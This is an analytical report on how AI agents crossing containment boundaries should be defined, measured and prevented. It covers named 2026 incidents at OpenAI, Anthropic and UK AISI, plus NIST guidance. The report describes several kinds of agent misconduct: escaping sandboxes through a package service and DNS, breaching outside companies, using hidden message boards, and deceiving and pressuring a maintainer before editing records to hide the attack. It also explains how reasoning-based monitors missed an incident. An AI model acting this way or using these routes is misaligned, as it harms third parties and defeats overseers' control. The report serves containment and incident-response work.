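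The two definitions can overlap because the federal one covers more than attacks. It includes events that jeopardise information or systems without lawful authority, but also violations of security policies and "acceptable use policies". If the museum's acceptable use policy covered its agent, the unauthorised purchase could fall under both definitions. The footnote's distinction is therefore more useful for looking at an incident in two ways than for sorting incidents into two groups.

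### When an outsider caused the action

The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from an adversarial prompt injection or an "intentionally backdoored model" (one altered so that a particular trigger produces unwanted behaviour). They do not regard these actions as "the primary cause" of a control incident. This exclusion is hard to apply, as some variations on the museum's agent show.

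| What reached the agent | What the agent did | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page, telling it to send the loan records to a stranger | Sent them | No, because an adversary instructed it |
| Hidden text telling it to send one record | Sent every record and deleted its log | Probably, because nobody instructed the additional actions |
| An ordinary database manual containing the line "now delete the old table" | Deleted the loan records | Yes, because the manual's author was not an adversary |
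| By chance, a trigger phrase that an attacker had planted during training | Switched off its log | Apparently not, although nobody gave an instruction that day |
| An innocent question from a visitor about who had lent a painting | Revealed a name that the museum keeps secret | Yes, if significant, because the visitor is neither the operator nor an adversary |

In the cases of the hidden text and the database manual, the agent mistakes something it has read for a command. The classification depends on what the writer intended. The agencies have avoided the question of the model's intent, but investigators may now have to establish the intent of a writer they don't know.

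The wording could also confuse people who know NIST's earlier *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes prompt injection as causing an agent to take "unintended, harmful actions". The two documents are compatible, because an adversary can instruct an agent to do something its operator never intended. But an engineer who reports every "unintended" action as a control incident will include many actions that the agencies exclude.

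The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar in December calls the exclusion a blind spot and argues that the document leaves victims exposed. An auction house whose customer records have leaked suffers the same loss whether the museum's agent acted on its own or followed hidden text. Its staff need to know quickly which records leaked and which passwords to change. Mitiga sells incident response, so the co-founder has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about victims does not depend on that.

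In a sponsored article summarised by Lebanon24, an expert at BeyondTrust, which also has a product to sell, argues that the exclusion is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the agent's intent when an incident begins. Investigators start with an account, its permissions and a log of actions, where a hijacked agent may look the same as one that has gone beyond its instructions.

There is a good case for eventually separating boundary crossings caused by prompt injection from those an agent makes uninstructed. After a prompt injection, the museum should find the page that carried the hidden text and warn others whose agents might read it. After an uninstructed action, it should check whether other copies of the model behave the same way, since the next incident may need no attacker. Combining the two would also hide how often agents exceed their limits without being instructed to,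 the figure developers most need to judge a new model.

The separation has a precedent outside government. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 scheme that classifies "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional failures and backdoors as intentional ones.

According to National Law Review, the agencies do ask operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were only a step towards another target. But an operator might read the exclusion as a reason not to apply this advice after a prompt injection. To avoid this, a standard could require operators to start the response and the notifications as soon as an agent exceeds a limit, without having to state the cause until the later report.

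### Containment as a rule for every action

Raftari approaches the matter differently. He describes containment as a "system invariant", meaning a condition that must hold throughout a run. Like Anderson's reference monitor, a separate component checks every proposed action a before the agent can carry it out:

Allow(a) = 1[a ∈ A_scope] × 1[resource(a) ∈ W] × 1[risk(a) < τ] × 1[q_t = valid].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The action must be within the task scope, the resource it uses must be on the allowlist W, its estimated risk must be below a threshold τ, and the agent's temporary authorisation q_t must still be valid. Any 0 makes the product 0, which blocks the action.

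If the museum's agent tried to send the loan records to the translation service, the second bracket would be 0 because the service is not on the list. The check would stop the transfer even with the proxy off, as long as it ran separately from the proxy. Raftari requires this separation so that authorisation is still enforced if the network settings are wrong.

Under this rule, containment fails each time a forbidden action goes ahead, so nobody has to identify the moment when an agent escaped. An agent that got out and sent 500 forbidden requests would have broken the rule 500 times. The agencies' definition, by contrast, mainly helps people classify an event after it has happened.

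Raftari deals with harm in a separate formula, so harm affects how serious a crossing is but not whether one occurred. The formula defines risk as the probability of an unauthorised crossing multiplied by its expected impact and its likely duration before containment. If two laboratories face the same probability and impact, but one would notice and contain a crossing in an hour and the other in six days, the slower laboratory's risk is 144 times as high.

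The rule has its own false positives and negatives. It would block the photograph store's new address until somebody updated the list, so pictures would be missing from the museum's catalogue. It would probably allow the three captions that help the thief, because it checks actions one at a time. It also cannot enforce an implicit policy, since someone has to write every limit in a form that software can check. Estimating an action's risk in advance may be harder still. Raftari proposes experiments to test the approach but reports no results.

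The rule could not cover everything the agencies want, but an operator could use it alongside the broader definition. The rule would stop actions that someone had thought to forbid, and the definition would cover harmful or surprising ones that got past it.

### What NIST plans next

NIST has set out further work in Internal Report 8621, which summarises its May workshop of more than 400 people. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services. They wanted more attention to containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, including ways to revoke its credentials. They also discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents.

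According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A prompt injection would probably belong in Part A. An uninstructed action might belong in Part B, but the October definition also includes uninstructed actions that break a limit without any prospect of harm, and it is unclear where those would fit.

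NIST also plans a "Community of Interest", in which organisations would share lessons and help shape the guidance, and it may revise its advice on logging. Task Group 8, part of its AI consortium, is to work on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to convene the group, but ExecutiveGov reports that its members had already commented on the October practices. The group may have started work before the workshop report was published. The road map sets no deadlines, so operators may have to use the October definitions for some time.

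### The definitions compared

In the table, "enough" means that passing the test satisfies the definition by itself, and "one way" means that passing the test can satisfy it if the definition's other conditions also hold.

| Definition | Something outside reached | Control defeated | Task scope exceeded | Intent to get out | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA define it | Not needed | One way | One way | Not needed | Not needed |
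| SI control near-miss, from the same agencies | Not needed | Not needed | A foreseeable risk of an incident is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cybersecurity incident in US federal law | Not needed | Not needed | Enough, if it violates a relevant policy | Not needed | Jeopardy without lawful authority is enough |
| Break-out in the benchmarks that Rashidi surveyed | Needed | Usually needed, though some planted weaknesses are misconfigurations | Not needed, as breaking out is the task | Not needed | Not needed |
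| Raftari's exploit-driven escape | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Raftari's misconfiguration-enabled exposure | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Breach of Raftari's rule for every action | Enough, if the resource is not on the allowlist | Not needed | Enough | Not needed | Estimated risk at or above the threshold is enough |

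## The 2026 incidents under each definition

The tests give the same result for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got past working controls. Their results differ for the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI, where the agents already had a route to the internet.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with the models' usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report says it ran the test in an environment separate from the public internet and its own internal systems. An internal service supplied the software packages the agents needed. Some other research workloads had filtered web access, so OpenAI's agents did not all have the same boundary.

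The report's chronology describes the agents' actions but does not quote their prompts, so it is unclear whether anyone had told them to stay off the internet.

Barriers failed at two levels. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet and, when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, got past them through the package service.

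The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them solve their tests. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials already exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more and more access. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers. They also stored material in a stranger's account at another company and relayed traffic through a customer's container at Modal, a cloud provider. Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents and did not intend to release.

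OpenAI says that the models "circumvented controls" and moved "beyond their sandbox environment". In a separate post, it calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the models as "breaking out of their testing environments". These descriptions are compatible with one another.

### Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment

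Anthropic's four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems the model could attack. Anthropic thought internet access was blocked, but it was open, so the models did not need to break through a barrier to reach it.

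Four runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, a released Anthropic model. According to Anthropic, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later analysis, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on.

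The more capable Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

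In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident happened in January but became known only in August. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as "unauthorized access" and denied that any model had deliberately tried to escape its test environment.

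### UK AISI's tests on the open internet

UK AISI's boundary was narrower from the start. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. Their task was to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. They had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law.

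In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It used invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering help to other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

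The 19 actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, were spread very unevenly between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). Even these figures need careful interpretation, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

AISI called the actions "unsanctioned" but said they were not a sandbox escape. According to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk, Anthropic agreed in a post on X that there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment.

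### Two less certain cases at OpenAI

In June, an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, according to TechRadar. It had reportedly known about the breach for a month by then, so the breach had probably gone unnoticed for seven or eight weeks.

The word "breached" suggests that the agent got past one of the portal's own protections, but it doesn't show how OpenAI's containment failed. If OpenAI let the agent browse the web for its task, the case resembles UK AISI's. If the agent was supposed to be offline, the case is closer to one of the other two cases, depending on whether a barrier broke or was missing.

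On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter. This counts as a defeated control if the filter was working and should have stopped that traffic. If nobody had set the filter up to cover that kind of traffic, the agent used a gap, as Anthropic's models did.

### The cases compared

| Case | Declared boundary crossed | Operator's control defeated | Task scope exceeded | Intent to get past the boundary | Harm | SI control incident |
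|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a means of finishing the task | Yes, private data and credentials taken | Yes |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes, if "no internet access" was a boundary | No, it was missing | Probably, though the prompt set no limit on targets | No clear sign | Yes, data taken and records deleted | Probably |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | As above | No, it was missing | Probably | Disputed | Yes, credentials taken | Probably |
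| Anthropic, research model | As above | No, it was missing | Probably | No clear sign | A real system compromised; losses unclear | Probably |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | As above | No, it was missing | Probably | Unclear | Real systems compromised; losses unclear | Probably |
| UK AISI | Not the sandbox, but the unwritten limits of the test | No, though an agent bypassed some of GitHub's restrictions | Yes | Not the sandbox | None found | Yes, through an implicit policy |
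| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | Yes, if the filter marked the boundary | Yes, if the filter was working | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, if significant |

Only the scope test and the SI control incident definition plausibly cover every row. That breadth is useful for reporting incidents but less useful for repair, because both put broken barriers, missing barriers and routes left open in the same category.

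### Whose control, and whose boundary?

The entries in the column on defeated controls depend on whose controls count. Anthropic's models exploited weak passwords and other basic weaknesses to break into real companies. UK AISI's agent used the Tor network, which disguises where traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If the victims' defences count, the Anthropic and AISI cases probably all involved defeated controls.

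Counting only the operator's controls makes more sense when judging whether containment failed. A company's login page is there to protect its own systems from strangers, and no laboratory should rely on it to contain an agent. An incident report should still record the victim's controls separately, because they matter a great deal to the victim.

The declared boundary in Anthropic's case is also less clear than it looks. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but does not forbid the agent from using a connection if it finds one. An agent that does find one could conclude that the statement was wrong, that the connection is part of the simulation, or that it should stop. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

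The wording also affects whether the attacks were "uninstructed" under the US agencies' definition. Anthropic's lawyer could argue, though weakly, that the models did as they were told, because Anthropic points out that a capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack an external system. But the instruction concerned a fictional target, and everyone involved had meant the exercise to stay offline, which looks like an implicit policy. National Law Review notes that the agencies' examples also include exploiting a weakness that comes from human error. Still, Anthropic could have shown what its policy was more easily if it had written one down.

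UK AISI's case depends even more on implicit policy. Because the institute gave the agent access to the whole internet, it can't cite a technical boundary that the agent crossed. It can only argue that any reasonable person would have known not to deceive a volunteer programmer. That argument is enough in this extreme case, but it would be harder to say whether an agent would be allowed to post a polite question on the same programmer's page.

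An explicit instruction to escape can change whether an escape counts as an incident. Anthropic now asks its partners to have a model try to break out of a sandbox before they use the sandbox for tests. The model should stop and report if it succeeds. Because escaping is the task, an incident begins only if the model continues after getting out. The sandbox episode with Claude Mythos Preview in April should be judged the same way. If a tester asked the model to get out, only what it did beyond that request could be a control incident.

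### How early each test would have raised an alarm

The Hugging Face attack qualifies under all the tests, but which one OpenAI used still matters for timing, because the events that led up to the attack began two months earlier.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. The attempt would have counted under the intent test because the agent was trying to get past the boundary, and under the scope test because nobody had asked it to attack an internal service. It was at least a near-miss under the US agencies' definition.

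On 12 May, another agent left a note in the package service to ask whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and began to use the service as a message board. They used credentials OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any flaw. A test based on defeated controls would have missed the message board, even though agents later used it to share stolen credentials.

By 26 May, the earliest date on which an event would clearly have met both the crossing test and the defeated-control test, agents had reached the internet through the package service. No event would have met the harm test until 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, or until 11 July if only harm to outsiders counted.

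OpenAI staff saw several of these events. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After the outage, OpenAI took the damaged service offline, removed the agents' access and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

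A rule that counted the first attempts as near-misses, and required a senior person to review them, would have given OpenAI several chances to connect the events. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Still, a broader definition would not have guaranteed a better decision, since the staff had already seen that something was wrong.

### Anthropic's denial and its later correction

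Anthropic said in its July statement that none of the models in its first three incidents had deliberately tried to escape, and that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic contrasted its case with OpenAI's, where models had exploited an unknown flaw.

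The first claim may be true, but it is weak evidence of good behaviour, because a model that finds an open route has no reason to attack a closed one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) makes the same point: the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". Finding out how they would treat a working barrier requires testing them against one. Anthropic later built simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, and others that it could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders.

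Anthropic revised the second claim in its August statement, where it said that the incidents were not "operational issues alone" and named two problems in the models' behaviour. These were recklessness and motivated reasoning, which here means reading evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

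Most of its new evidence came from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the surrounding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the original seems to have had enough information to work this out.

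The research model continued the attack in most of the replays, so it may have been luck that it stopped in the original incident. Anthropic had presented that outcome as a hopeful sign in July.

None of this shows that the models wanted to be outside. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. The correction concerns whether the models knowingly risked harming real people, but the intent test depends on whether they acted to get past a boundary. Anthropic could therefore be right that no model tried to escape, even if it was wrong in July to put most of the blame on the set-up.

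A similar confusion affects the OpenAI case. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was describing how the agent explored his company's systems, which it did with some caution. His description is compatible with the agent having deliberately bypassed OpenAI's network controls after they blocked it.

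### Was it the set-up or the model?

Some commentators blame the people who ran the tests. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that giving hacking agents internet access and relying on prompts to contain them creates the conditions for misconduct. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says that UK AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which casts the institute as the attacker and the model as its tool.

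They have a good case, since Anthropic accepts that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as planned, and UK AISI admits that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. AISI's arrangement was even looser than the one Chaos Labs criticises, because its prompts did not forbid anything on the internet. AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need explicit prohibitions.

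The set-up explains how the agents could reach real systems, but only part of why they attacked them. Experiments that change either the set-up or the agents, while holding the other fixed, give some idea of how much each contributes.

Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5 was much harder to influence. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an experiment in which AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

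Changing the model also made a large difference. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent under similar conditions, which suggests that access to the open internet does not fully explain the attack. These figures do not measure how often Mythos 5 would attack in general, because every replay started after the original agent had already made considerable progress towards the attack.

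A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the worst of what Opus 4.7 did, but relying on one with Mythos 5 would be unwise. "Misconfiguration" accurately describes what went wrong with Irregular's network, but not the incident as a whole.

It doesn't fit UK AISI's network at all. The institute deliberately left internet access open, and the connection worked as intended. AISI misjudged what agents would do with it, and says it did not revisit that estimate quickly enough as models improved.

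### What the label changes

The terms "escape" and "misconfiguration" are not safe guides to blame, although people tend to associate the first with a surprising machine and the second with a careless operator. OpenAI's agents escaped by almost any definition, but the company had two months of warnings and restarted the tests a day before the agents got out again. Anthropic's case was a misconfiguration, but responsibility for it was divided. Irregular built the environments, Anthropic wrote the prompt, and neither checked that the two matched. Anthropic chose to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which avoids a long argument but leaves open which company should check the network the next time two companies share the work.

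The labels are more useful for deciding what to repair. In its August statement, Anthropic distinguished "sandbox escapes", where a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should not be able to access, from "sandbox misconfigurations". It searched its recent internal tests for both and found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to an external compromise. A stronger sandbox would not have fixed these misconfigurations, which had to be found by checking the settings.

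OpenAI's settings, by contrast, did roughly what it intended, but the package service between the agents and the internet had flaws that nobody knew about. Checking the settings again would not have found them. OpenAI removed the service from its research environment, put every workload in a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

UK AISI responded by ending default internet access for agents. Anyone who wants to give an agent access now has to justify it, and UK AISI is also adding finer network controls to its simulated networks.

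Both labels leave out a cause common to the incidents at all three organisations. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's first known attempt came from an agent that could not open its spreadsheet links. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and its research model turned to real companies after failing to reach their fictional targets. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. This can't be the full explanation, because other AISI agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed. But checking that a task is possible takes little work compared with rebuilding a sandbox, and both Anthropic and AISI now require it. The early Opus 4.6 attacked after failing to abort, which suggests that agents also need a reliable way to give up.

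Labels can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's reasoning for recklessness after the event. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it relied on the model's reasoning and classified the internet as simulated. Anthropic's investigators made the same mistake in July. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

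If a crossing happens during training, fixing the sandbox may not be enough. OpenAI's research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. In July, after OpenAI had closed off that board, agents running the model found a new way to build one. OpenAI does not show that the training caused this, but a model that gets rewards while using a forbidden route could plausibly learn to look for another. Later that month, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.

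## What evidence shows that a boundary holds

Anthropic's incidents began with an unchecked assumption that a test environment was offline. To show that it complies with a containment standard, an operator has to collect evidence before, during and after each run instead of relying on such assumptions.

### From the written boundary to the restart

Suppose a laboratory tests a model's hacking skills in virtual machines. It first writes down the boundary. The practices that Anthropic set for outside evaluators on 31 August offer a simple default, which is a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox connects only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also wants the prompt to state the scope of the exercise and the monitor to receive the same scope. A second person can then check the network rules, the prompt and the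 monitor's instructions against the written boundary.

Next, someone has to confirm that the environment is sealed, which Anthropic requires before every evaluation. Reading the settings may not be enough, because settings don't always work as intended. A script inside the virtual machine could try to reach an outside server by every available route, including DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did so through a DNS misconfiguration. The laboratory should also run the script in an environment that it has deliberately left open, to check that the script can detect an opening.

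A check of this kind only shows that the environment matches the declared boundary. In July, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search would probably not have prevented its incident later that month, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. The changes AISI reported on 1 October therefore also covered how it designs its tests and how it decides about risk while they run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

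In their October practices, the US agencies suggest placing canaries in test environments, according to The Vanguard USA. A canary is a planted item that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake administrator's password on a neighbouring server. Any attempt to use the password sets off an alarm. A canary can detect an agent that got out by a route nobody had imagined, but only if the agent touches it. Security staff should trigger each canary from time to time to confirm that the alarm still works.

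The monitors also have to run somewhere the agent can't edit, such as on the network. UK AISI discovered its incident that way, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

OpenAI relies more on AI monitors. The first layer checks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test was somewhat generous because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like and recorded agents can't change tactics. The September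 incident is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the US guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. The method may also be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill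 and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The US agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering, so a laboratory would need a rule for stopping a run that it can no longer monitor.

Adversarial exercises test whether the barriers withstand a determined attempt to get out. In the escape tests that Anthropic asks of its partners, the model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration. It then tries to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends long tests because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a rare escape could easily not appear in the first few. The US agencies want both humans and AI systems to attack the controls and the monitors, but would use AI systems only where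 an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Such exercises would also cover cooperation between agents.

The laboratory also needs records of what it ran. SC Media proposes that each evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records software teams keep of changes to live systems. Those records show which version ran, under what configuration, who approved it and what changed. With such receipts, if an evaluator discovers a fault three months later, its customers can find out whether their runs were affected. The US agencies also want operators to preserve the model's weights and the environment after an incident, to the extent that investigators need them.

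Before restarting agents, an operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work. The agencies would let runs start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Such checks can find many problems. In April, before any of this became public, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required every fixed environment to pass a new certification. The certification flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

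### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose the laboratory completes 100 runs without a crossing. If each run independently has a probability p of a crossing, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the crossing rate after 100 clean runs, so the laboratory can exclude only rates above that. A 3 per cent rate would produce more than 4,000 crossings in a programme the size of Anthropic's first review.

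That review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4.3 in 100,000. A laboratory relying only on clean runs would need about 70,500 of them to rule out a rate that high.

If Anthropic's runs had been independent, the 95 per cent range around its figure would be roughly 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000. But four of the six runs involved the same model attacking the same company, and all six took place in environments built by Irregular. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures, including one from OpenAI, to a single issue in one evaluation scenario.

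A shared fault like this can make even a large number of clean runs very weak evidence. If a laboratory spreads 1,000 clean runs over ten environments, and any fault would affect every run in its environment, the effective sample size is ten. The upper bound on the share of faulty environments is then about 26 per cent, whereas the rule of three applied to 1,000 runs would give 0.3 per cent. An average over all runs also understates the risk in the runs that the fault affects. If only 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had had an open connection (an invented figure), the rate among those runs would be 6 in 1,000, about 140 times the published average.

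Replacing the model also resets much of the count. If the laboratory does this after 900 of 1,000 clean runs, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new model, and the bound goes back up to 3 per cent. Changing the task can have the same effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that controlled tests support statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set. It also points out that succeeding at a task proves a model can do it, so test results set a lower bound on the model's abilities. Escape exercises can likewise prove that a boundary fails but not that it holds, which is why Anderson did not think attack teams could prove a system secure.

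Finally, a run can look clean because nobody noticed the crossing. If the monitors catch a fraction d of crossings, and catch each one independently, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If monitors catch half of all crossings, 100 runs with no detected crossings give an upper bound of 6 per cent on the crossing rate. If they catch only a tenth, the bound is 30 per cent. The laboratory can estimate the share its monitors catch by staging crossings and counting how many are detected, but the estimate will be too high if real crossings are harder to detect than staged ones.

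Anthropic's later review shows how hard boundary crossings can be to detect. It covered about 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million of them, nearly 2 per cent, for closer inspection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a count of known crossings made before August would not have included it. Dividing four by 481 million would not give an escape rate, because the search presumably covered many transcripts in which a model had little opportunity to escape.

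### Six assumptions behind a test result

Singh and colleagues separate a test's results from the conclusions someone wants to draw about a system in use, because the results can be correct without supporting those conclusions. They list six kinds of assumption that connect the two, and argue that stating them lets a reviewer see exactly which one a counterexample undermines. Their examples mostly concern robots, but each assumption also applies to containment.

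| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test environment matches the real one in the respects that matter | The laboratory tests a copy of its download service that lacks a flaw in the live version |
| Coverage | The tests include the relevant events and kinds of attacker | Every test uses one agent, but real runs use hundreds that can share discoveries |
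| Observability | The monitors record what reviewers need to see | The logs include web traffic but leave out DNS queries |
| Containment | Any harm during the test stays within known limits | An agent succeeds in an escape test on a machine with a live internet connection |
| Transfer | The result carries over to the setting the claim is about | The agent behaves well only because it recognises a test |
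| Governance | The right people review the evidence and it affects the decision | A reviewer dismisses a genuine alarm as false |

Whether test results transfer to ordinary use may be the hardest thing to establish. An agent in UK AISI's sandbox worked out who was running it by finding the institute's name in network settings and security certificates. An agent that knows it is inside a government testing body could behave differently than it would in an ordinary office.

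Human review can fail even when automated monitoring works. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Checklists, limits and safety cases

A standard could turn this evidence into a rule in several ways. One is a prescriptive checklist, which tells the operator what to do, such as blocking the internet and keeping keys outside the sandbox. An auditor can check each item quickly, and a small company knows what to buy. But an operator can complete the list and still be exposed to a danger that its writers didn't foresee. OpenAI's package service might well have passed a checklist written in early 2026, since its flaw was unknown then.

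An outcome limit sets a required result, such as no more than one crossing per 100,000 runs, and lets the operator choose how to meet it. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 300,000 independent runs without a crossing to demonstrate that rate, and would have to repeat them for most new models. A limit on reported crossings would also reward poor monitoring, because operators that monitor less carefully would find and report fewer crossings.

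A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. AISI began sketching safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. OpenAI proposed using them for training in September 2026, and by November it had introduced them into its own process. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

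For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can act on the live internet before staff stop it. The operator would then have to support at least three smaller claims: that the environment has no open route out (using seal checks), that the barriers withstand serious attack (using adversarial exercises), and that staff can halt a run fast enough (using timed drills). A reviewer could challenge any part of this argument. For example, they could question whether the 18 minutes between OpenAI's September breach and a human review was fast enough, given that Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems in the hour or so it was online.

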